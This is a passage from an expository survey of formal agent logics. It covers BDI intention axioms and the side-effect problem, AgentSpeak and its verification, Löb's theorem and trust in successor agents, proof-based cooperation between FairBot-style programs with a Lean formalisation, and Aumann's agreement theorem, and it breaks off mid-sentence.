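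But everything she believes is then true in all the worlds compatible with her goals. If she believes that the sun will rise, its rising is one of her goals. This result is known as the transference problem. If she believes that fillings always hurt, being in pain later is also one of her goals.

Cohen and Levesque reply that the pain need not be a *persistent* goal. If the patient hears about a good anaesthetic, she will drop the goal of being in pain and keep the goal of having the filling. Rao and Georgeff object that this reply works only if she changes her mind. Suppose she believes until the filling that it will hurt and that she isn't in pain yet, and then has it done. She has had the goal of being in pain all along and drops it only when she believes she is in pain, so it meets the definition of a persistent goal.

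In Rao and Georgeff's logic, the patient's beliefs might allow a single tree with two branches, one on which she has a painful filling and one on which she stays at home. Her goals allow a tree with only the first branch, as strong realism requires. But they may also allow a second tree where the filling is painless, which matches nothing she believes possible. The filling happens in both trees and the pain in only one, so the filling is a goal and the pain isn't. The same construction shows that she can intend the filling without intending the pain, however firmly she believes that fillings hurt.

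Rao and Georgeff (1991) acknowledge in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* that this approach has a drawback, which is that it weakens the asymmetry thesis. Under the axioms, if an agent intends that a filling be optional, she must believe that it is, so Ip implies Bp for statements about options. She can also intend that the filling be inevitable while believing that it isn't, because she could still stay at home. Neither result is absurd, since committing oneself to something more or less means making it inevitable, but they don't match the informal thesis.

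Meyer and colleagues describe a third condition, due to David Sadek, which requires only that some world be compatible with both the agent's beliefs and her goals. An example with three worlds shows that this condition allows all of Bratman's norms to hold together. At w1 the patient has a painful filling, at w2 the dentist is ill and nothing happens, and at w3 she has a painless filling. Her beliefs allow w1 and w2, and her goals allow w1 and w3, so w1 satisfies Sadek's condition. The filling is a goal, and she neither believes nor disbelieves that she will have it. She believes that it would hurt, but the pain is not a goal.

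| Condition on worlds | No goals believed to be false | No need to believe in success | No need to want side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| All goal worlds are belief worlds (Cohen and Levesque) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every belief tree has a matching goal tree with the same or fewer branches (Rao and Georgeff) | In part | In part | Yes |
| At least one world is both (Sadek) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi extend the asymmetry thesis to beliefs and goals that come in degrees, and show that their version avoids both the side-effect problem and the transference problem.

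A logic that does not require the patient to intend side effects may also fail to require her to intend means. Suppose she believes that she will have the filling only if she makes an appointment. The tree or world in which she has the filling without the pain can also be one in which she has it without the appointment, so she can intend the filling without intending to make an appointment. The norm about means and ends forbids this incoherence, so it must be added as an extra axiom. The axiom must use the earlier formula, on which she believes that she must *intend* the means, or it will cover side effects as well.

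Under all three conditions, goals and intentions are still closed under logical consequence, so anyone who intends to have a filling and a check-up intends to have a check-up, and everyone intends every theorem. Rao and Georgeff note that one could avoid this by giving up K and necessitation. *A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (2025) interprets intention in this weaker way. Each world has a list of sets of worlds, and the agent intends p if the set of worlds where p is true is on the list. A set can be on the list while a larger set that contains it is not, so the agent need not intend everything that follows from what it intends. The paper also proves that its axioms are complete, meaning that they yield every formula that is true in all its models, which Rao and Georgeff had left open for their own logic. *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* does something similar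 in a programming language, where an agent may have p and q as separate goals without having "p and q" as a goal.

### Testing a programming language against the logic

By 1996 Rao saw a large gap between these logics and the systems that people actually built. Proving theorems in the logics was too complex, so programmers stored beliefs, desires and intentions as ordinary data and did without modal operators. Rao's answer was AgentSpeak(L), a small language modelled on one of the working systems. A program in it consists mainly of plans such as this one:

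```
+!buy_bread :
    at_home & shop_open
    <- ride_to_shop; pay.
```

The first line names a goal, the second lists what the agent must believe before it may adopt the plan, and the third gives the actions in order.

It is not obvious whether an agent that runs such plans obeys Bratman's norms. Suppose the programmer forgets to include `shop_open` in the plan. An agent that believes the shop is shut will then adopt the plan and set off. Whether the agent intends something it believes impossible depends on whether believing the shop is shut amounts to believing it can't buy bread, and nothing in the plan connects the two beliefs.

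Bordini and Moreira (2004), in *Proving BDI properties of agent-oriented programming languages*, therefore first had to define what it means for a running program to believe, desire or intend something. They based their definitions on the language's operational semantics, the rules that determine how a program's state changes at each step. These definitions let them determine which of nine principles, derived by Rao and Georgeff from the asymmetry thesis, AgentSpeak(L) satisfies. There are three principles for each pair of attitudes. For intention and belief, the first is that an agent does not intend what it believes false, the second is that intending something does not imply believing it, and the third is that believing something does not imply intending it. The other six are the corresponding principles for intention and desire, and for desire and belief.

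A result of this kind holds for every program in the language. To check a single program, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues translate it automatically into the input language of a model checker, a tool that searches the states a program can reach for one that violates a stated property. They write the properties in a simplified BDI logic, so a programmer could check whether the shopper ever sets off while believing that the shop is shut.

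### Typed specifications

Z is a notation for specifying software that combines set theory with types. In 1998 Mark d'Inverno and Michael Luck rewrote AgentSpeak(L) in Z and found omissions in Rao's original description. Plan selection illustrates how types can reveal an omission. An English description might say only that if several plans apply, the agent selects one. In Z, the writer must declare selection as a function from sets of plans to plans, using one arrow if the function is total, meaning that it gives a result for every input, and another if it is partial. Selection has to be partial because the set of applicable plans may be empty. On choosing the partial arrow, the writer will probably notice that the specification must also say what happens to a goal for which no plan applies.

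Typed agent languages perform similar checks on the programs themselves. In simpAL, which Alessandro Ricci and Andrea Santi developed in the early 2010s, each agent has a role that lists the tasks it can perform, and the compiler rejects a program that assigns it any other task. In Jason, by contrast, a widely used implementation of AgentSpeak, a program that misspells a goal as `buy_braed` in one place starts normally and fails only when the agent takes up that goal and finds no plan for it.

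These types catch references to goals and plans that don't exist. They don't enforce Bratman's norms, since an agent can still adopt a correctly spelled goal that it has every reason to think impossible. Preventing this would require the type of an intention to refer to the agent's current beliefs, as a dependent type can, and the program to recheck its intentions whenever those beliefs changed.

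### Revising intentions

Rao and Georgeff's commitment policies specify when an agent may drop an intention, but not which of several intentions to drop or what to adopt instead. Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE*, takes its standard for revision from Grant and colleagues. After revision, an agent's beliefs should be consistent, and its intentions should be compatible with one another and with those beliefs. The intentions should also be the best available.

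Leask's main example is a Mars rover that collects rocks and puts them in a bin. It heads for a rock that turns out to be the tip of an enormous boulder, so it should give up on that one. Later its wheels slip, and one rock falls into the bin by accident while another falls on the ground. The rover should drop its intention to deposit the first rock, which is already in the bin, but should pick up the second and try again.

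Under Cohen and Levesque's definition, intending that the rock be in the bin means having the persistent goal of having put it there in roughly the way one expected. The accidental slip does not achieve this goal, but the goal is still possible, because the rover could take the rock out and put it back properly. Without the extra clause that spared the student from having to climb the wall, the rover would therefore have to keep its intention.

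GROVE avoids such results by considering what the agent could still do. It finds the sequences of steps that could achieve each goal and combines them into possible joint schedules, which may interleave steps towards different goals. It then removes the schedules that the agent can't carry out and selects the most preferred of the rest. Conflicts between intentions appear as schedules that can't be carried out, so the agent may abandon a half-finished task if a better one is incompatible with it. Since the number of schedules can be enormous, Leask also gives a version that considers only a sample of them, and states conditions under which it still selects a rational schedule.

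AgentSpeak programmers normally write plans by hand. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) looks for a way to generate them from ATL, a logic whose formulas state what an agent or group of agents can bring about regardless of what the others do. An agent with a generated plan would presumably have better grounds for thinking its goal possible than one with a handwritten plan, where the programmer has to remember to include checks for the conditions the plan depends on.

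## Trusting one's own proofs: Löb's theorem and self-reference

An agent that acts only on proofs of safety could follow two norms. It may act once it has proved the action safe, and it may build a successor that follows the same rule. To justify the second norm, the agent needs to conclude that a successor that acts only on proofs of safety will do only safe things. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that an agent reasoning in a formal system generally can't draw this conclusion, even though it seems obvious, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955.

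### Löb's theorem

Let S be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the natural numbers. We can code sentences and proofs as numbers, so for each sentence φ, S has a sentence □φ that means "S proves φ". (The box no longer means "unavoidable".) By Löb's theorem, if S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ (as stated in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014).

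By Löb's theorem, S can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ. For example, S can prove "If I can prove that the bridge is safe, then it is safe" only if it can prove that the bridge is safe, even though the conditional seems right for any bridge.

The proof uses K, axiom 4 and necessitation, three principles from the logic of belief that also hold for provability. It also uses a sentence L equivalent to "if S proves L, then φ". Gödel's method of coding sentences as numbers guarantees that such a sentence exists.

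| Line | Formula | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □φ → φ | Assumption |
| 2 | L ↔ (□L → φ) | Construction of L |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → φ) | Line 2, by necessitation and K |
| 4 | □L → (□□L → □φ) | Line 3, by K |
| 5 | □L → □□L | Axiom 4 |
| 6 | □L → □φ | Lines 4 and 5 |
| 7 | □L → φ | Lines 6 and 1 |
| 8 | L | Lines 7 and 2 |
| 9 | □L | Line 8, by necessitation |
| 10 | φ | Lines 7 and 9 |

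Suppose S proves that everything it proves is true, in the sense that it proves □φ → φ for every sentence φ. Then S proves every sentence, including 0 = 1. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S cannot prove even the case where φ is 0 = 1, because □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 amounts to the claim that S is consistent.

### Deciding whether to build a successor

Suppose a machine called Alpha is considering whether to build another, Beta. Both reason in S, and each takes an action only after proving that the result will be safe. Alpha would like to argue as follows.

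1. If I build Beta, it will perform some action b.
2. Beta performs b only if S proves "if Beta does b, the result is safe".
3. So if Beta does b, the result is safe.
4. So building Beta is safe.

Alpha can establish the first two steps by reading Beta's program. The third step goes from "S proves it" to "it is true", and by Löb's theorem Alpha can justify that only by proving for itself that b is safe. But Alpha doesn't know what b will be, and if it could predict everything Beta might do, it would have little need for Beta. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, use the name "Vingean Principle" for the requirement that an agent be able to trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this problem as part of "robust delegation", and adds that an embedded agent's own future self is part of its environment, so Alpha has the same difficulty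 trusting its future self.

*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) shows that even much weaker forms of trust fail. Suppose Beta is only allowed to prove theorems, and reports that it has proved A, a sentence that would permit Alpha to act. Alpha knows exactly how Beta reasons, but it still has to get the proof and check every line, even though it knows the check will succeed. Similarly, Alpha may have a short proof that a proof of A exists, but still need the proof of A itself, which may be astronomically long.

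Letting Alpha act on □A whenever it may act on A would deal with these two cases, but not with every case. Suppose Alpha proves "A or □A" without proving either half. Either half would permit the action, but Alpha still has no permission to act. A similar problem arises with general statements. Let A(n) be "the number n does not code a proof of 0 = 1 in S". S can prove that every instance of A(n) is provable. If n codes no such proof, a finite calculation confirms it, and if n does code one, S is inconsistent and proves everything. But S can't prove "A(n) for every n", because that would amount to proving its own consistency. An agent whose permission depended on the general statement could not act, even though it knew that it could prove each case.

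### Knowledge and belief as predicates

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a parallel result about knowledge in 1960, while studying the surprise examination puzzle. They treated "knows" as a predicate that applies to names of sentences, as "is provable" does. Let N be a sentence equivalent to "Ann does not know N".

1. Suppose Ann knows N. What she knows is true, so N holds, and so she doesn't know N. Hence she doesn't know N.
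2. That conclusion is equivalent to N, so N is true.
3. The argument used only logic and the principle that if Ann knows N, then N is true. If she knows this principle, and knows what follows from what she knows, then she knows N.
4. This contradicts the first step.

The paradox of the knower needs axiom T, which says that whatever Ann knows is true. Provability in S avoids the paradox because S can't prove T for its own proofs. No sensible logic of belief contains T, but *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) points out that K, axiom 4 and necessitation still yield Löb's theorem for belief once the language has self-referring sentences, and that the standard logics of knowledge and belief then become inconsistent.

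This includes KD4, the system with which Hintikka explained Moore's paradox. Let M be equivalent to "Ann does not believe M". If Ann believed M, she would also believe that she doesn't believe it, which is the Moorean combination that KD4 excludes. KD4 therefore proves that she does not believe M. This is equivalent to M, so KD4 also proves M, and by necessitation she believes it. Páez's and Rieger's replacements for axiom 4 exclude the same combination, so they lead to the same contradiction. An agent that must believe every theorem and can never hold a Moorean belief has no consistent attitude to M. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* offers two weaker logics that avoid the contradiction.

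### Making the sentence ungrammatical

This trouble did not arise earlier because B was an operator. An operator attaches to a sentence, and the grammar builds each formula out of shorter ones, so M would have to be a proper part of itself, which is impossible. A predicate attaches to a *name* of a sentence, and a sentence can contain its own name, or a description that picks it out, without containing itself.

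Operators make it hard to generalise. One can write Bp → p for any particular p, but not "everything Ann believes is true" or "Bob knows something that Ann doesn't". The norm about successors needs such a generalisation, "whatever Beta proves is true". The grammar also cannot fully prevent the contradiction, because adding M ↔ ¬BM as an axiom, perhaps to describe an agent who is thinking about such a sentence, brings it back without using a predicate.

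In the 1930s Alfred Tarski kept the truth predicate and divided the language into levels. Sentences at level 0 contain no truth predicate. "True₀" applies only to those sentences. Sentences that contain "true₀" are at level 1, "true₁" applies to them, and so on. "This sentence is not true₀" is therefore at level 1, where "true₀" does not properly apply, so no contradiction follows. The same device works for "knows", but then nobody can say that everything she knows, at whatever level, is true. In Saul Kripke's 1975 example, Dean says that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon says the same about Dean, so each statement has to be on a higher level than the other. Two agents that reason about each other face the same problem.

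Typed languages block the sentence in a similar way. In Lean, if `B` turns propositions into propositions, one might try to write

`def M : Prop := ¬ B M`

Lean rejects this because unfolding the definition of `M` never terminates. Types also come in levels, each belonging to the next. The first version of Martin-Löf's type theory had a type of all types, itself included, and in 1972 Jean-Yves Girard derived a contradiction from it. But typing still allows sentences to be coded as numbers inside Lean, so Löb's theorem applies to Lean as well.

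Weaver explains why giving Alpha a truth predicate would not help. A predicate that applies to sentences containing it leads to contradiction, and one that applies only to the old system does not cover proofs that use the new predicate, as Beta's presumably will. Kripke's partial truth predicate does not help either, because Löb's theorem holds for any consistent extension of S.

### Descending chains

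Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest repair gives each successor a weaker system than its maker's. Alpha reasons in S₂, which has the axiom that whatever S₁ proves is true. Beta reasons in S₁, which has the same axiom about S₀. Alpha can now take the third step of its argument because the step concerns S₁, not Alpha's own system.

But a line of agents that begins with S₁₀₀ can have only a hundred successors, and the last can't build anything. It is also odd for a machine to improve itself by accepting fewer axioms each time. Weaver writes that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an endless line of agents whose systems never fall below a given strength, but that the constructions have a "nonstandard flavor".

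Restricting the environment is another option. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) describes certain proof-based agents that can approve successors like themselves, provided they can prove some basic facts about the environment where the successors will act.

### Weaver's assertibility predicate

Weaver's own proposal adds a predicate J, where JA means that A is *assertible*, or that there is a perfect justification for asserting it. The axiom A → JA is called capture. Weaver omits the converse, JA → A, because assuming it would mean accepting every justification as sound, including those that rely on the converse itself. The logic is intuitionistic, so it does not assume that every sentence is either true or false.

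These restrictions make self-reference harmless. If W is equivalent to "W is not assertible", the system proves that W is false, since W would imply both that it is assertible (by capture) and that it isn't (by the equivalence). The system can't also prove that W is not assertible, which would imply W, so no contradiction follows.

The system also proves that every sentence it proves is assertible. Weaver lets an agent act on JA ("A is assertible") whenever it may act on A. Suppose Alpha has proved "A or □A". If A holds, JA follows by capture, and if □A holds, JA follows because whatever the system proves is assertible. Alpha may therefore act without knowing which case holds. The general statement about every n works too, because if every instance is assertible, so is the generalisation.

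How far this trust is justified depends on the base system. The axioms for J don't rule out that every sentence is assertible, including 0 = 1. Suppose the base system is Peano arithmetic together with the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This system is consistent, but once we add J, it proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and under Weaver's rule the agent may then do anything. Weaver proves that this cannot happen if the axioms of the base system are true. The agent could not justify that assumption to begin with, so its designers have to make it.

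The rule also does not let Beta act on its own. Alpha can accept one reported theorem, but to let Beta act it must vouch for every judgement that Beta will make. Weaver suggests either forbidding Beta to do anything except prove theorems, or counting occurrences of J. In the second scheme, Alpha may act if the goal is assertible with κ₁ copies of J in front of it, and Beta may act if it is assertible with κ₂ copies, where κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, and so on forever. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all these equations, because they cannot decrease forever. But any finite set of the equations is consistent, so the whole set is too. The result is another descending chain, which never reaches the bottom because its height has no definite value.

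### Trust without proof

Löb's theorem doesn't apply to agents who reason with probabilities, an observation Demski and colleagues credit to Stuart Armstrong. Such agents still face a version of the paradox, which arises with a sentence equivalent to "my probability for this sentence is below 1". If an agent that knows its own probabilities exactly gives the sentence less than 1, it is certain that the sentence is true and should give it 1. But if it gives the sentence 1, it is certain that the sentence is false. In 2013 Paul Christiano and colleagues proved that an agent can avoid this contradiction if it knows its probabilities to arbitrary precision but not exactly. No program can compute the probabilities they describe. Logical induction is computable, but a logical inductor comes to trust its later probabilities only in the long run.

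Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change itself. In their model, an agent has a policy that assigns an action to every observation, and some actions change what the agent will do on later observations. They assume that a policy's expected utility depends only on the resulting behaviour. For every policy that includes self-modification, another produces the same behaviour without it, so an agent that chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself.

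Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because a single calculation settles every decision, so the agent has no later decisions to trust. An agent that makes each decision separately is more realistic, but it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, and forgets its first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it assigns probability q to pressing green on the other occasion, green is worth 10q dollars and red 5(1 − q), so it will press red whenever q is below one third. Such an agent might want to become a different kind of agent. They can exclude this only by assuming that the agent never falls into such traps, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". They try to replace it with narrower assumptions and present all their results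 as sketches.

### Two programs that wait for a proof

Löb's theorem is a problem for Alpha, but it helps agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator loses 1. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so the usual prediction is that both defect.

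In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz considered a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing. A pair of programs is a *program equilibrium* if neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself form such an equilibrium. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) calls this equilibrium highly fragile, because adding a comment to one copy makes the other defect.

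FairBot, a program studied by Barasz and colleagues, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and defects otherwise. When FairBot plays against itself, informal reasoning suggests an endless regress. The first program cooperates only if it proves that the second will, which requires proving that the second proves that the first will, and so on. No finite proof could contain all this, so both proof searches should fail and both programs should defect. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome of a version of this game. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, about 95% predicted defection.

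They were wrong. Let A be "the first program cooperates" and B "the second program cooperates".

1. If S proves A, the second program finds the proof and cooperates, so □A → B.
2. In the same way, □B → A.
3. If S proves "A and B", it proves each of them, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
4. By Löb's theorem, S proves A ∧ B.

Both searches therefore succeed and both programs cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. The regress never starts because the proof goes through the sentence L from the table, with "both cooperate" for φ, and has finite length. The two programs need □φ → φ only for this φ, and their own code makes it true, whereas Alpha needed it for every sentence and couldn't have it.

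*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same argument in its proof that two FairBots are in equilibrium. If S proves only truths, neither player can gain by switching programs, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no replacement can earn more than 2. The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages and can even search for proofs in different formal systems.

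FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, even though defecting would give it a better outcome. PrudentBot, from the same paper, avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The obstacle from Löb's theorem returns when that opponent is FairBot. FairBot defects against a program that always defects, but proving this requires showing that FairBot's search fails, and Peano arithmetic can't show that without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot must therefore search for this second proof in a stronger system, in which the consistency of Peano arithmetic is an axiom.

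Barasz and colleagues don't conclude that rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They consider perfectly reliable exchange of source code very artificial, and the computations might be impossibly long.

### Limited searches, and a check in Lean

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") therefore follows FairBot's rule but considers only proofs of at most k symbols. CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection") has the same limit but cooperates by default. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length shows that, for large k, two DupocBots cooperate and two CupodBots defect. One would expect the opposite from their default actions.

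Critch and colleagues conjectured, but couldn't prove, that when DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. By symmetry the two programs should do opposite things, and DupocBot never cooperates with a defector, so DupocBot should be the one that defects. But the symmetry may not be exact, because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs doesn't swap them in the proof checker, so a proof about one action might be slightly longer than the corresponding proof about the other.

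In November 2026, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* for a proof system they designed to be symmetric. The system is Peano arithmetic with two extra constants, one for each action, and an axiom that one constant is 0 and the other 1, without specifying which. Exchanging the constants turns any proof into another of the same length, so corresponding searches succeed or fail together. The researchers also had to choose the programs' names carefully, because a program's ordinary code number would stay the same when the actions were exchanged. The result holds for every k, but only for this system. The argument would not work without changes in a system that fixed cooperation as 0 and defection as 1.

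Duclaux and colleagues checked all this in Lean. An earlier Lean library covered programs with unlimited searches, and theirs appears to be the first for programs with limited ones. It has about 159,000 lines, most of them written by language models, and took about two months. Lean checks every proof, so it doesn't matter who wrote them. To check that the theorems mean what they should, a reader has to study ten definitions, including those of proof length and of a program playing an action.

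The work also exposed a mistake by Critch and colleagues about DIMCID, a program they had described that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". As an easy exercise, they asked what DIMCID does against a program that always cooperates, and answered that both cooperate. With a large enough k, DIMCID actually defects against everyone. Its condition uses the arrow of ordinary logic, so the condition is true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID defects can therefore easily be extended to a proof of the condition, which makes DIMCID defect, so by Löb's theorem there is a proof that it defects. Mally's logic of "ought" has much the same fault, since it also uses the arrow for a stronger "if" than the arrow can express.

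The outcomes of some matches are still unknown. One program in the library cooperates with everyone except CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot because it searches for a proof that DupocBot *is* CupodBot and finds none. To cooperate too, DupocBot would have to prove, within its limit of k symbols, that a search of the same size fails. Such a proof would imply that the system can also prove, in about k symbols, that no proof of about that length ends in a contradiction, and nobody knows whether consistency proofs can be that short.

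Duclaux and colleagues therefore simulated a population of eight programs twice, assuming first that the short proofs don't exist and then that they do. In the simulations, programs that earn more than average become more common. Every simulated population ended in full cooperation under the first assumption, and 95.9% did under the second.

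## Aumann's agreement theorem checked in Lean

People who disagree usually hear only each other's conclusions, but Aumann's agreement theorem implies that this can be enough to end the disagreement. The theorem is popularly summarized as "rational agents cannot agree to disagree." More precisely, Aumann (1976) proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the set of probabilities a person starts with, and posteriors are her probabilities after she accounts for her evidence.

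Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Ann and Bob begin by treating every bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. Ann gets heads, so her probability that the next toss will land heads rises to 2/3. Bob gets tails, so his falls to 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. Inferring this is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other made, because three heads in four tosses also give 2/3. But the theorem implies that if they keep announcing their revised probabilities, they will eventually agree.

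### Partitions, posteriors and common knowledge

An event is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's gown and says that it was his fault. He already knew this, and he could see from her glare that she did too. He said it so that she would know that he knew.

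Aumann's model replaces this endless list with a few definitions:

- A *state* describes everything relevant about a situation, and an *event* is a set of states.
- An agent's *information partition* divides the states into cells. She learns which cell contains the true state, but can't tell the states within it apart.
- She *knows* an event if her whole cell lies inside it.
- Her *posterior* for an event E is the share of her cell's prior probability that falls within E, or p(E ∩ cell)/p(cell).
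- An event is *public* if it consists of whole cells of Ann's and also of whole cells of Bob's, so that whenever it happens, both know that it has.
- An event is *common knowledge* at a state if it contains a public event that includes that state.

The last definition matches the informal one. Ann knows that Bob knows E if E contains every cell of Bob's that overlaps her own. Each further "knows that" requires E to contain also the cells that overlap the ones already included. The states eventually reached this way form the smallest public event containing the true state, so E is common knowledge exactly when it contains all of them.

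### Two people who merely know that they disagree

Aumann also gives an example with four equally likely states. Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and E is the event {1, 4}.

| State | Is E true? | Ann's cell | Ann's posterior | Bob's cell | Bob's posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 2 | No | {1, 2} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
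| 3 | No | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 |
| 4 | Yes | {3, 4} | 1/2 | {4} | 1 |

Suppose the true state is 1. Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. Ann's posterior is common knowledge because it is 1/2 in every state, but Bob's isn't. Bob can't rule out state 3. In state 3, Ann would think state 4 was possible, and in state 4 Bob's posterior would be 1. So Bob doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior, and the theorem doesn't apply.

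Ann and Bob come to agree if they tell each other their posteriors. Bob announces that his is 1/3, which rules out state 4 for both of them. Ann then announces that hers is still 1/2. In state 3 she would now know that E was false, so her announcement rules out state 3. Only states 1 and 2 remain, so Bob's posterior becomes 1/2.

### The proof

Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for E is q₁ and Bob's is q₂. Let C be the smallest public event that contains the true state. Then Ann's posterior is q₁ and Bob's is q₂ at every state in C.

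1. C consists of whole cells of Ann's. In each of them, p(E ∩ cell) = q₁ × p(cell).
2. Adding these equations over all her cells in C gives p(E ∩ C) = q₁ × p(C).
3. The same argument for Bob gives p(E ∩ C) = q₂ × p(C).
4. Aumann assumes that no possible combination of Ann's and Bob's information has probability zero, so p(C) is positive. Dividing by it gives q₁ = q₂.

In the example, C contains all four states. Ann's posterior of 1/2 equals the prior probability of E, as step 2 requires. Step 3 fails because Bob's posterior varies across C, although its average is also 1/2. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because it is mathematically trivial once the definitions are in place.

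### Four assumptions in the definitions

Aumann's statement of the theorem mentions only a common prior and common knowledge of the posteriors. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman finds four more assumptions in the proof, each of which says that something is common knowledge. For each one, Lederman describes a situation in which it fails and the two agents agree to disagree. In all of these situations, the agents share a prior, update it correctly, know what they know, and have only true evidence, but they don't have common knowledge of all this.

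| What the proof assumes to be common knowledge | Agents in the countermodel | Their posteriors |
|---|---|---|
| Which prior they share | Evens and Odds | 1/2 and 1/3 |
| That each gets her posteriors by conditioning the prior on her evidence | Arnheim and Diotima | 1/3 and 1/2 |
| That anyone who knows something knows that she knows it (axiom 4) | Clarisse and Walter | 1/2 and 5/8 |
| That each updates only on truths (axiom T) | Yes and Maybe | 0 and 1/2, if the prior is uniform |

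The first countermodel has six states. Evens's cells are {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, and her prior gives every state 1/6. Odds's cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. His prior is the same as hers in states 1 to 3, but in states 4 to 6 it gives 4/9 to state 5 and 1/9 to each of the other five states. The event is {2, 4, 6}, the even-numbered states.

Each of Evens's cells contains one even and one odd number, so her posterior is always 1/2. Odds's posterior in the cell {1, 2, 3} is 1/3. In {4, 5, 6}, the two even states have a combined prior of 2/9 out of 6/9, so the posterior is also 1/3. Each agent's posterior is therefore the same in all six states, which makes both posteriors common knowledge.

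Now let the true state be 1. Evens and Odds have the same prior there, and both condition it on true evidence, but their posteriors are 1/2 and 1/3. The proof fails at step 3, where we would have to add up Odds's cells using two different priors. Odds thinks the state may be 3, and if it were, Evens would think it might be 4, where the priors differ. So although they share a prior, and Odds knows it, he doesn't know that Evens knows it.

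One could object that in state 4 at least one of them must have an irrational prior, so the example only shows that rationality has to be common knowledge. Lederman answers with a seven-state example in which Leo and Ulrich share a prior in every state, but that prior differs between states. It is common knowledge that they share a prior, but not which one, and they still agree to disagree, with probabilities of 2/3 and 1/2.

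The last example in the table is the simplest. It has two states, α and β, and β is the true one. Yes is certain of β in both states, while Maybe considers both possible. Yes is right, but Maybe can't rule out that Yes is wrong. So it is enough that one person thinks the other *could* be mistaken, which is true of most real disagreements.

People have used the theorem to argue against common priors. Jurors and scientists who have talked for a long time seem to disagree openly without being irrational, so, the argument goes, they must have started from different priors. Lederman's examples block this inference, since such people may instead be unsure about each other's priors, reasoning or evidence. Aumann had already suggested that even people who respect each other may each think the other makes systematic errors in calculating posteriors, which amounts to doubting the second assumption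 in the table.

Aumann also pointed out an "implicit assumption" that the information partitions are common knowledge. He argued that this loses no generality, because a full description of a state includes how each person gets information in it. The same argument doesn't work for priors, because if a full description of a state includes each person's prior, the prior can vary from state to state, as it does for Odds.

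### The formalisation and the "unproven proof"

In 2026 Ruiz Chen, Ben Eltschig, Scott Kominers, Ken Ono and Jujian Zhang wrote *We Can't Agree to Disagree, Formally*, whose subtitle describes their work as "assumption accounting" in Lean, which means working out exactly which assumptions a theorem depends on. Their files, in Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree*, cover Aumann's theorem and a version for *p*-belief, in which the agents only need to be confident to at least degree *p*. AxiomProver, the company's AI system, proved both, and the group then tidied the proof of Aumann's theorem by hand.

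*Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years* (Lichtenberg, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, brought the news to the public. It says that Axiom's system found an assumption that Aumann had "stated but never actually proved", and that nobody had mathematically proved the theorem until then. But Aumann did prove the theorem, in the four steps above. The complaint about an unproved assumption is confused, because a theorem's assumptions are what its proof starts from. The article doesn't name the assumption, but Aumann's remark about the partitions fits the description best, since he stated it openly and defended it in only a few sentences.

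A more specific account comes from a reader of the Lean proof, Michael Frank Martin, who commented on Aaronson's post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*. Martin writes that the common prior assumption is stronger than the theorem needs. If Ann's prior is μ₁ and Bob's is μ₂, it is enough that

μ₁(E | C) = μ₂(E | C)

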